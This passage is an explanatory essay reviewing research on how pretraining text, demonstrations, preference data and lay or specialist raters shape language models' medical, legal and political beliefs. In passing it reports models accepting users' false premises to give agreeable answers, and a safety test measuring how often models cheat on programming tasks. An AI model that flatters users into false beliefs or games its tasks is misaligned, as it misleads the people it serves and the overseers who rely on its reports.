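Each column represents only about 48 answers, from four models and 12 claims, but the difference between the columns is still informative. Current models may do better than these, which date from 2024 or earlier. When asked directly whether chelation therapy, a treatment for metal poisoning, cures cancer, all four models answered that no reliable evidence supports this. When asked how chelation therapy treats cancer, Flan T5 answered that doctors use it for that purpose, while Alpaca and Llama suggested that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. Much of the problem was therefore a failure to correct the user, as with the patients' questions in *MedRedFlag*. Models given further training on medical text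 still supported the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that assumed the claims were true.

Jia and colleagues then searched large public collections of pretraining text for documents that mentioned both parts of a claim, such as "vaccines" and "autism", close together. GPT-4o classified up to 100 documents per claim as supporting it, opposing it or unclear. The next table shows the supporting documents as a share of those that supported or opposed the claim. The figures are for Dolma, the collection used to train OLMo.

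| Claim | Share of documents in support | Estimated number in support |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride in drinking water raises cancer risk | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

Alpaca, Flan T5 and OLMo, the three models whose pretraining text is public, failed to deny the claims about magnets and fluoride. The claim about autism has far more supporting documents than those two, but even more documents reject it. The researchers concluded that the share of documents supporting a claim predicts a model's errors better than the number does.

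Even the share is a poor predictor across the full set of claims. Its rank correlation with the models' tendency to support a claim was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few claims, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The correlation for the number of documents was −0.20.

Even a stronger correlation would not prove that the documents caused the errors. A false belief that is common on the web is probably common among raters too, so the errors could come from either source. To test the cause, researchers would have to remove the documents, retrain the model and ask the same questions.

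Preference data may not have been needed for these errors, because Alpaca and Flan T5 learned from demonstrations without any preference optimisation. Raters could still have influenced Alpaca indirectly, because its demonstrations came from an OpenAI model that had itself learned from human judgements.

The documents that supported the disputed claims came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from research journals. Lay people, and companies that sell remedies, can therefore influence a model's medical answers without working as raters.

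### When every stage leans the same way

Outsiders cannot compare the training stages of most commercial models because the data are secret, but OLMo 3's data are public. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the stances of OLMo 3's training documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and compared them with the model's answers after each stage.

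Before the model was trained on demonstrations, its stances already correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those in its pretraining text. After that training they correlated at 0.96 with the demonstrations, and after preference optimisation they correlated at 0.93 with the preference data. The high early correlation does not establish that pretraining set the model's stances, because the pretraining text, demonstrations and preference data all leaned the same way on all eight issues. The model would have resembled each of them whichever was responsible. Ceron and colleagues also say that the correlations do not show that changing the data would change the model.

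*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found a similar match on legal controversies. It compared models' political leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with those of their pretraining text and with public opinion in surveys. The models' leanings strongly reflected the text but did not correlate strongly with the surveys. This counts against the idea that models simply end up with the public's opinions. It is weaker evidence about raters, whose opinions may differ from those of survey respondents. Also, whether a case was rightly decided is often a question of values, on which there is no misconception to find.

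### Swapping the pretrained model

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether replacing the pretrained model changes a model's behaviour more than replacing its demonstrations does. It measured cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. For example, people show a cognitive bias when they prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equally good.

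The researchers trained two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of demonstrations. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases. Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared demonstrations. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretrained model and 0.028 when they were grouped by demonstrations. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained showed the same pattern.

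Both scores are close to zero, so even models with the same pretraining differed a good deal. Some biases also became strong only after training on demonstrations. One was belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects people's judgement of whether an argument is logical. On one measure of it, T5 scored −0.03 after pretraining and 0.50 after training on its usual demonstrations, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the demonstrations between the models, most were still biased in the direction typical of their pretrained model. Pretraining seems to have determined how each model would respond to later training, even though the bias was not visible at first.

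This is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, because Itzhak and colleagues changed one thing at a time. But they did not use preference data, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of raters who compare answers. Training may also affect a bias in reasoning differently from a belief about fluoride.

### What reward models inherit

Pretraining can also affect the reward itself, because developers build the reward model from a pretrained language model. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had the models score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

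Compared with the reward models built on Gemma, those built on Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. One developer had trained a reward model on each base using the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

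To see whether more preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings:

- With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed open.
- In a separate series with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap. It took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely overcome it.
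- A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the Llama one at the largest amount of data.

Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and may also preserve its values.

The researchers started from versions of Llama and Gemma that had already been trained to follow instructions, and that training might have caused the difference. But they found the same difference in the versions that had only been through pretraining.

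An inherited preference can become much stronger during optimisation. Suppose that raters are evenly split on a false claim, but the reward model scores answers that make it 0.3 points higher because of its pretraining. If the language model makes the claim in 10% of its answers and β is 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, and the share rises to 69%. An observer who compared the model before and after this stage would probably attribute the increase to the raters, even though they were evenly split.

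However, "Love" and "Freedom" are neither true nor false, and the preference data may have contained few pairs relevant to choosing between them. If so, training on that data would have done little to change the reward models' original leanings. An inherited error about antibiotics for colds might disappear much faster if the data contained many pairs in which one answer recommends them and the other advises against them. Christian and colleagues tested only very short answers and no medical or legal claims, so this is a guess.

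### Demonstrations against preferences

In the experiments behind *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues followed a model's opinions through training on demonstrations and then on preferences. They asked 50 questions on each of 11 topics, and GPT-4o gave every answer a probability of supporting the topic, being neutral or opposing it. The average of these probabilities is the model's stance distribution:

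v(T) = average of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)] over the answers on topic T

A model with v = [0.3, 0.6, 0.1] on immigration, for example, is mostly neutral and leans towards support. The drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers during a stage of training:

M_s = v_s(after) − v_s(before)

Here s is one of the three stances. If the neutral share rises from 0.4 to 0.6, its drift magnitude is +0.2.

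The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of demonstrations. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca consists of examples written by an OpenAI model. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral responses by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised its neutral share by 1 point and its supportive share by 15. The models had picked up the stances of their demonstrations. Among the examples about immigration, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

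Nobody designed either dataset to teach opinions about immigration. In a sample of neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals to take a position, which GPT-3.5 probably learned to give in its own training. If human raters rewarded GPT-3.5 for such refusals, their preferences reached the new models as demonstrations. A medical error could reach a new model the same way, and a developer who studied only that model's preference data would miss it.

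The next stage, preference optimisation, changed the models' stances less. The researchers used PPO, which relies on a separate reward model; direct preference optimisation (DPO); and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. With UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the largest change on immigration was 0.18, about half the change WildChat had caused. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27. The researchers call the effect minimal, which seems too strong for changes of this size, but the models mostly kept the stances they had learned from the demonstrations.

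Something similar may happen in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them only on demonstrations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They compared these models with the released versions, which had been trained further. Both behaved much alike on safety tests, such as how often they complied with harmful requests or cheated on programming tasks. The researchers warn against assuming that this holds for other companies' models, and they did not test medical or legal beliefs.

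Deleting demonstrations of an unwanted attitude may not remove it from the model. In a follow-up, the team at Google DeepMind reports that filtering out examples of unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly badly. A developer who deletes every demonstration that recommends antibiotics for colds should still test whether the model recommends them.

### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that stances changed so little more because of the preference data than the training methods. They measured the distance between the stance distributions of the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, which they call the value gap. The gap was very small for most pairs in both UltraFeedback and Anthropic's early HH-RLHF comparisons.

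When two answers differ little in attitude, training mainly reinforces other differences between them, such as length. If both answers recommend antibiotics, the rater's belief about antibiotics, right or wrong, has no effect on the result.

To test the effect of a wide gap, the researchers had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They made two versions of the data, one with the supportive answer always marked as preferred and one with the opposing answer always marked as preferred. The table shows how far each method moved the smallest Llama model, already trained on WildChat, towards the preferred stance.

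| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

With DPO, the preference data almost completely replaced the stance on abortion that the model had learned from demonstrations, in whichever direction the researchers chose. SimPO moved the model mainly towards support, and PPO hardly moved it at all.

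Raters' preferences can also shift a model's attitudes under PPO. When the researchers started from models trained on Alpaca, PPO increased opposition by up to 0.54. (The paper prints the same changes for Llama and Qwen here, so one set is probably a mistake.) Weakening the KL penalty also allowed PPO to move the model further, as the formula predicts. Some of DPO's apparent strength may come from larger updates, because its learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the model, was 20 times higher than that of PPO or SimPO. As in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, the same preferences had very different effects depending on how the researchers trained the model.

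### From political opinions to medical and legal facts

*Value Drifts* tested small models on political and social topics. Because GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, that part of the experiment could not show how human raters affect a model. Crowdworkers chose between the answers in HH-RLHF, and the models' stances changed little there too, so a small value gap is not just a product of automated ratings.

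The two answers a rater compares may differ more on factual questions than on political ones. Two chatbot answers about immigration are often both cautious and balanced. But if a user asks whether he must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, one answer may say yes and the other no. A rater who believes in the waiting period and chooses the first answer gives the model a clear signal in favour of a false claim. Such a pair resembles the researchers' synthetic data much more than their ordinary data.

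How often raters see such pairs depends partly on what the model has already learned. Developers often take both answers from the same model. If it gives a false answer with probability p, and the two answers are independent, the probability that one is false and the other true is:

P(answers differ) = 2p(1 − p)

If a model gives the false answer to a question 1% of the time, about 2% of the answer pairs for that question will contain one false answer and one that avoids the error. That share rises to 18% if the model gives the false answer 10% of the time, and peaks at 50% if it does so half the time. If the model always or never repeats the misconception, no pair offers that choice, so raters can neither reward the misconception nor reject it, even if all of them are specialists.

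Raters therefore have the most opportunity to change an attitude when the model is undecided. Even then, contrasting pairs may be scarce. If the model were wrong about antibiotics and colds 10% of the time, a dataset with 100 pairs on the topic would contain about 18 contrasting ones. The synthetic data had about 860 prompts for each topic, most with a wide gap. None of these studies measured how many contrasting pairs it takes to change a model's answer to a single factual question, or how many such pairs real preference data contain for medical and legal claims.

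The experiments suggest that raters influence a model's attitude most when the answers they compare differ on the disputed point and the developer optimises strongly for their choices. If either condition is missing, the attitude probably depends more on pretraining and demonstrations.

Under these conditions, raters are more likely to reinforce a model's acceptance of a user's false claim than its false answers to direct questions. A model that has learned from plenty of good text that vaccines do not cause autism will seldom say that they do, so misinformed raters will have few chances to reward that answer. But when a user takes the false claim for granted, the model may correct it in one answer and accept it in the next. Raters can then choose between the two, and they often prefer agreeable answers. Alpaca and Flan T5 accepted some false premises without any preference training, so this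 habit can arise without raters. Raters could still strengthen it, even in a model that answers direct questions correctly.

Raters could have more influence on factual beliefs where the pretraining text is divided, as it is on whether fluoride causes cancer. A model trained on such text may answer either way, which would give raters many pairs of conflicting answers to judge. But if the text is divided because the public is, many lay raters will probably believe the false claim too.

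## Are specialists' judgements a better training signal?

If many lay raters believe that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer, a developer could have toxicologists judge the answers instead. To test whether training would pass their better judgements on to the model, researchers can change only the labels.

### What more accurate labels can do

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, ran such a test using MedCalc-Bench, a public benchmark in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is. For the benchmark's labels, GPT-4 picked out the relevant facts from the notes and a script calculated the score. At least 27% of the labels were probably wrong, or gave a score that nobody could calculate from the notes.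 In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale also counted one item twice.

The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each score five times, and generally kept a new label if at least four results agreed. Three doctors then worked out 50 of the most disputed scores, one doctor per case. The new labels matched the doctors' scores in 74% of these cases, and the original labels matched in 20%.

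Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Before training, the model answered 28% of the doctors' 50 questions correctly.

| Accuracy after training | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, against doctors' labels | 38.4% | 51.9% |
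| 887 questions, against the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The gap in the first row is about seven questions out of 50, and the researchers chose those 50 because the two sets of labels disagreed on them so strongly. The second row covers far more questions, but both models were graded against the kind of label that only one of them was trained on. On related medical tests, the advantage was about one percentage point. The models' accuracy differed much less than their labels did, since the original and new labels disagreed on roughly a third of the 887 questions.

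The experiment shows that more accurate labels can make a model more accurate. It does not show who should supply the labels, because models had helped produce both sets and the doctors supplied only the test. The task also suits this kind of training unusually well, because a medical score is a single number and a wrong answer gets no credit for being well written. When raters compare two paragraphs, length and layout can outweigh a correct fact.

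OpenAI has involved specialists more directly. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped it update GPT-5, for instance by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. On the company's automated test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of answers that met its standards rose from 27% to 92%. On conversations about suicide and self-harm, it rose from 77% to 91%.

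These are large improvements, but the test measures compliance with guides that OpenAI wrote and outside experts reviewed. Lay raters who had studied the same guides might have produced a similar result. Psychiatrists and psychologists also judged the new model's answers and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones than from GPT-4o. GPT-4o differs from GPT-5 in many other ways, so the clinicians' labels can't account for the whole reduction.

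### When three psychiatrists rate the same answers

A reward model can learn from specialists only if their labels follow a pattern it can find. Jafari and colleagues measured how consistent such labels are in psychiatry. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practising on other examples. Each then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

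The researchers' main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_answers is the variance due to differences between the answers, V_raters is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V_rest is all other variance, including that from a rater's lapses. If all three psychiatrists agreed on the score for each answer, and the scores differed between answers, the ICC would be 1. The table shows five of the eight factors. Jafari and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor and one of at least 0.60 as good.

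| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |

Across all eight factors, only about 27% of the variation came from the answers themselves. Averaging over more psychiatrists makes the result more stable, and a standard formula predicts by how much:

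ICC_k = k · ICC / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC)

Here k is the number of raters. If other psychiatrists resembled these three, then to reach 0.60 a developer would need four of them per answer for active listening, six for correctness and 16 for boundaries. When OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, it usually paid one contractor for each.

Correctness is the factor most relevant to misconceptions, and its ICC was only 0.204. This does not necessarily mean that the psychiatrists often disagreed about facts, because the ICC also falls when the answers are all of similar quality. If nearly all 360 answers were medically sound, small differences in scoring would be enough to produce a low figure.

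Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The value for boundaries, −0.203, means that the psychiatrists disagreed about 20% more than chance would predict. This can happen without anyone trying to disagree. If one psychiatrist gave every answer a 2 and another gave every answer a 4, two scores drawn at random from the whole set would match about half the time, but the two scores for any single answer never would.

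Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, while psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but a steady difference in strictness would be enough to produce a negative alpha.

The distinction matters for training because comparisons remove differences in strictness. If A scores two answers 4 and 5 and C scores them 1 and 2, both would choose the same answer. Preference data from these psychiatrists might therefore be more consistent than their ratings. Comparisons would not solve the problem with boundaries, though, because C saw hardly any difference between the answers on that factor and would have had to choose for some other reason.

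### Three clinical outlooks

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards to find out why their ratings differed. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and rated harmless answers fairly generously even if they offered little help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know.

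C gave high scores for boundaries only to answers that explicitly identified the model as an AI and not a professional, which explains the low scores. C wanted this because the model lacks information about how isolated a user is or whom he could turn to. A required only that an answer suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy.

The researchers doubt that longer discussion would have helped. One psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible position, and the ratings might then have reflected group pressure. They also object to averaging, because averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, a rating neither psychiatrist believes is right.

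A developer could still get much better agreement on boundaries by instructing the psychiatrists in advance to check whether an answer contains the reminder that C wanted, which almost anyone can do. But the instruction would adopt C's view, so the psychiatrists' agreement would not be evidence that the view is right.

Differences in outlook may also explain less of the disagreement than the interviews suggest. People can explain their ratings coherently afterwards even if they rated partly inconsistently. The raters studied by Ghafouri and colleagues contradicted themselves, but each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have done the same. The study also included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common each outlook is.

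The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. Their scores lay 0.602 points from the average on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 on self-harm, 0.564 on delusions and 0.461 on ADHD, the lowest. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in its figures hallucinations rank marginally first. The range was narrow, although the gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant. Developers can't count on specialists to agree more closely when a mistake could be fatal.

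### Why OpenAI reports better agreement

OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 answers in serious mental health situations agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable or undesirable. The company calls this reliability "fair".

The two results may be closer than they seem. Clinicians who choose between two verdicts will often agree by luck, and OpenAI's percentages include this luck. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, removes it:

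κ = (P_observed − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

OpenAI doesn't say how often its clinicians chose each verdict, so kappa can't be calculated from their 71–77% agreement. If they called half of the answers desirable, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they called 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28.

The scales also differ. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 3 and another gives it a 5, they disagree considerably on Jafari and colleagues' scale, but both might call the answer desirable in OpenAI's study. The answers also came from different models and conversations. So the two studies don't contradict each other, and they don't show that OpenAI's clinicians were more reliable.

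The percentages also do not show that specialists are more consistent than lay people. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. However, they were ranking answers to many kinds of prompts, and clinicians may have had the harder task.

### What clinicians choose when they compare answers

Specialists who can recognise an error may still choose an answer for other reasons. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians put their own questions to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. By November 2025 the site had collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, most of them doctors.

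The clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of these choices. GPT-4o-mini sorted the reasons into categories. About a third concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, clinicians also mentioned clear presentation more often than accuracy, but in the detailed results only depth and detail came up more often than accuracy. Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers, but length made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for other features of style, while bold text still did.

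These reasons don't prove that clinicians care more about detail than about truth, because detail is a sensible basis for choosing between two correct answers. Some clinicians also caught errors that a lay rater would almost certainly have missed. One recognised a sign of Alzheimer's disease in an image of brain tissue and noticed that one of the models had described a structure that wasn't there.

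But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. One clinician asked for the dose of propofol, an anaesthetic, needed to insert a breathing tube. A dermatologist who asked this might be little better than a lay person at telling a right answer from a confident wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may favour answers that are persuasive but incorrect. A developer who wants accurate labels should therefore send each answer to someone who already knows the subject or has time to look it up.

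Some of the benefit of specialists' labels might come from the extra time and care they take. The clinicians spent an average of two and a half minutes on each comparison, with a median of 55 seconds, whereas Wu and colleagues say that users of a similar public site typically spend a few seconds. A developer could also pay lay raters to take more time and care. No one has compared clinicians' and lay people's judgements of the same pairs when both groups have equal time.

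### Professionals' own misconceptions

Training in a field does not remove every false belief about it. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) asked white Americans about 11 false claims of biological differences between Black and white people. The participants were 92 lay people from Mechanical Turk and 222 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). About 73% of the lay people and 50% of the trainees said at least one claim was possibly, probably or definitely true.

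| Claim about Black people compared with white people | Lay people | First-year students | Third-year students | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their skin is thicker | 58% | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| Their blood clots more quickly | 39% | 29% | 3% | 4% |
| Their nerve endings are less sensitive | 20% | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| Average over all 11 false claims | 22% | 15% | 5% | 7% |

Trainees who held more of these beliefs tended to rate a Black patient's pain about half a point lower than a white patient's on a scale from 0 to 10. They were also about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend suitable pain relief for the Black patient.

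Going by the table, the professionals would still be better raters than the lay people. If each group decided the 11 claims by majority vote, the lay people would accept only one, that Black people have thicker skin, and the residents would accept none. If one person judged each answer, a resident could also get it wrong, since a quarter of them thought the claim about skin at least possibly true. But there were only 28 residents, and people who call a claim "possibly true" might well reject it after reading a good correction.

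The students in each year were different people, so the table doesn't prove that medical school corrected anyone's beliefs. It also leaves out fully qualified doctors. In *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) looked at a related belief among experienced staff. They found that registered nurses, like other Americans, assumed that Black people feel less pain than white people.

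Models don't necessarily endorse more of these false beliefs than doctors in training do. In March 2024, Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave two models the age, sex and training year of each trainee in Hoffman and colleagues' study, then asked the models that study's questions. GPT-4 endorsed 9% of the false claims, compared with 12% for the trainees and 24% for Google's Gemini Pro. Both models are long out of date, but the result suggests that specialists' labels could introduce errors that a model doesn't already make.

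The choice of profession matters a great deal for stigma. *Schizophrenia spectrum stigma in healthcare* (Kruse and Dodell-Feder, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found stigma towards people with schizophrenia and related conditions in every health profession they covered. Stigma was generally lower among mental health specialists than among generalists, and among people with more professional experience. In one Japanese study in the review, psychiatrists showed the least stigma, while other physicians showed about as much as people outside medicine.

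Comparisons with the public have given mixed results. An Austrian survey in the same review found that mental health staff were notably more accepting than the public and more hopeful about recovery, although about a quarter of them thought people with schizophrenia were dangerous. A Chinese study found no difference in overall stigma towards schizophrenia between health workers and the public. *Tensions and Paradoxes of Stigma* cites two surveys in which psychiatrists held more negative stereotypes than the general population. *Attitudes to mental illness among mental health professionals in Singapore* reports that one of these surveys found similar attitudes in mental health professionals and the public. The two accounts could both be right if psychiatrists were more negative than their colleagues.

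Some of what these studies count as stigma may be realism. Several count pessimism about recovery as stigma, but psychiatrists may be pessimistic because they spend much of their time with the most severely ill patients. As Kruse and Dodell-Feder point out, "recovery" can mean anything from the end of all symptoms to a better quality of life, and many studies don't specify which. Even so, a developer who hired doctors to make a chatbot less stigmatising might be disappointed, particularly if few of the doctors worked in mental health.

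### Fact, judgement and value in the same answer

Whether specialists' labels are better depends on the kind of question they address, and a single answer can raise several kinds. Suppose a user writes that she has taken an antidepressant for two years and wants to stop this week, against her doctor's advice.

Stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. A psychiatrist or pharmacist is more likely than a lay rater to notice if an answer denies this, and Ye and colleagues' experiment suggests that the model would learn the correction if training rewarded it clearly enough. If two specialists disagree about a settled fact like this one, they should look it up. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from medical notes. A note either records that the patient should seek emergency care if chest pain returns or it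 doesn't, so disagreement means someone has made an error.

How quickly she should reduce the dose is a matter of professional judgement. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that clinicians can disagree for good reasons on questions of judgement, such as whether a medical note is complete enough, and that researchers should keep a record of their differences. They cite a study in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI system's warnings were meaningful. Specialists are still the right people to ask about a safe dose, since their disagreement doesn't make a lay person's guess any better. But because they disagree, one specialist's label is weak evidence of what the profession thinks.

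Whether a chatbot should help her at all once she has decided to ignore her doctor is largely a question of value. On Coyne's account, a representative group of the public could have the authority to decide it. Jafari and colleagues add that patients, carers and peer support workers have relevant experience of their own.

A psychiatrist who gives a single verdict on a whole answer may reject it because she thinks chatbots should never discuss stopping medication. The reward model may then learn to give low scores to accurate information about withdrawal.

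### The missing comparison

Most of the evidence for specialist labels comes from surveys of what specialists believe and from experiments that varied something other than who supplied the labels. Abou Mrad and colleagues examined a closely related question, whether a model judge's labels can replace clinicians'. Among clinical models trained on judges' scores, they found no prospective study that isolated the difference between clinicians' labels and a judge's and measured the result clinically and independently of that judge. The nearest study compared scoring criteria revised by physicians with criteria drafted by a model, and tested the results only on benchmarks.

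They propose a matched trial in which two models would start from the same base and learn from the same cases, with the same number of labels, training method and computing power. A model judge would supply the labels for one, and clinicians would write or independently check the labels for the other. The researchers would decide beforehand how much worse the judge-trained model could be without endangering patients, then test whether it stays within that margin.

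The proposal doesn't include lay raters, but adding a third model trained on their labels would make it the experiment needed to address the dispute about misconceptions. The researchers would also have to choose the test carefully. If psychiatrists picked the model they preferred, the one trained on psychiatrists' labels might win because it had learned their taste in tone and detail. For settled facts, the researchers could avoid this by checking the answers against published evidence and including enough claims on which lay people and specialists disagree.

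## Giving specialist raters more weight

A developer who trusts specialists more than lay raters can still use both, either by giving the specialists' votes more weight or by sending specialists only the questions that need them. Either way, the developer has to know how accurate each rater is on the question at hand, which is harder to find out than the rater's overall accuracy.

### Why more lay raters may not help

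In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. His jury theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct, that every voter has the same probability of choosing it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. The table shows how often the majority is right under these assumptions.

| Number of raters | Each is right 70% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
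|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

More raters help with claims that most people judge correctly, but make the result worse for a popular misconception.

Real raters do not make their mistakes independently either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never influence one another can still make correlated errors, because they share evidence and ways of thinking. Two raters who have never met may both wrongly believe that you must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person, because they watched the same crime dramas.

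The same article distinguishes a person's general competence from his competence on a specific kind of question. The first is an average of the second:

P(right) = Σ P(right | x) · P(x)

Here x is a kind of question and P(x) is its share of all questions. Suppose 80% of claims are straightforward and lay raters judge 90% of these correctly, while the other 20% involve popular misconceptions and lay raters judge only 40% of those correctly. Their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. A developer who tested them on a mixture of claims would see a good score and could easily miss that they do worse than chance on misconceptions.

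### Weighting votes by accuracy

When raters differ in accuracy, the best rule is a weighted vote. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give the weight that Nitzan and Paroush derived in 1982:

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the rater is right, so a rater who is right half the time gets a weight of 0. The developer adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the one with the higher total. No other rule makes fewer errors on average if the raters' errors are independent, the developer knows each p, and both answers are equally likely to be correct before any ratings are counted.

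Suppose that five lay raters support a misconception and one specialist, who is right 90% of the time, opposes it. The specialist's weight is 2.20. Whether the specialist outweighs the lay raters depends on what the developer assumes about them.

| Assumption about the lay raters | Weight behind the misconception | Weight behind the specialist | Implied probability that the specialist is right |
|---|---|---|---|
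| 80% accurate, independent | 6.93 | 2.20 | 1% |
| 80% accurate, all repeating one source | 1.39 | 2.20 | 69% |
| 40% accurate, independent | −2.03 | 2.20 | 99% |

The first row uses the lay raters' general accuracy, which gives each of them a weight of 1.39, and the misconception wins easily. In the second row the accuracy is still too high, but the developer assumes that the five lay votes contain no more information than one, and this alone is enough for the specialist to win. The third row uses the lay raters' accuracy on this kind of claim, and the same six votes make it almost certain that the specialist is right.

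In the third row each lay vote has a weight of −0.41, so a vote for an answer counts slightly against that answer. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns that such weights, though mathematically optimal, can be problematic in real life because they reverse a person's vote. A developer who mistook an ordinary medical claim for a popular misconception would turn correct lay votes into evidence for the wrong answer. Setting negative weights to zero is safer. The specialist would then decide alone and be right 90% of the time.

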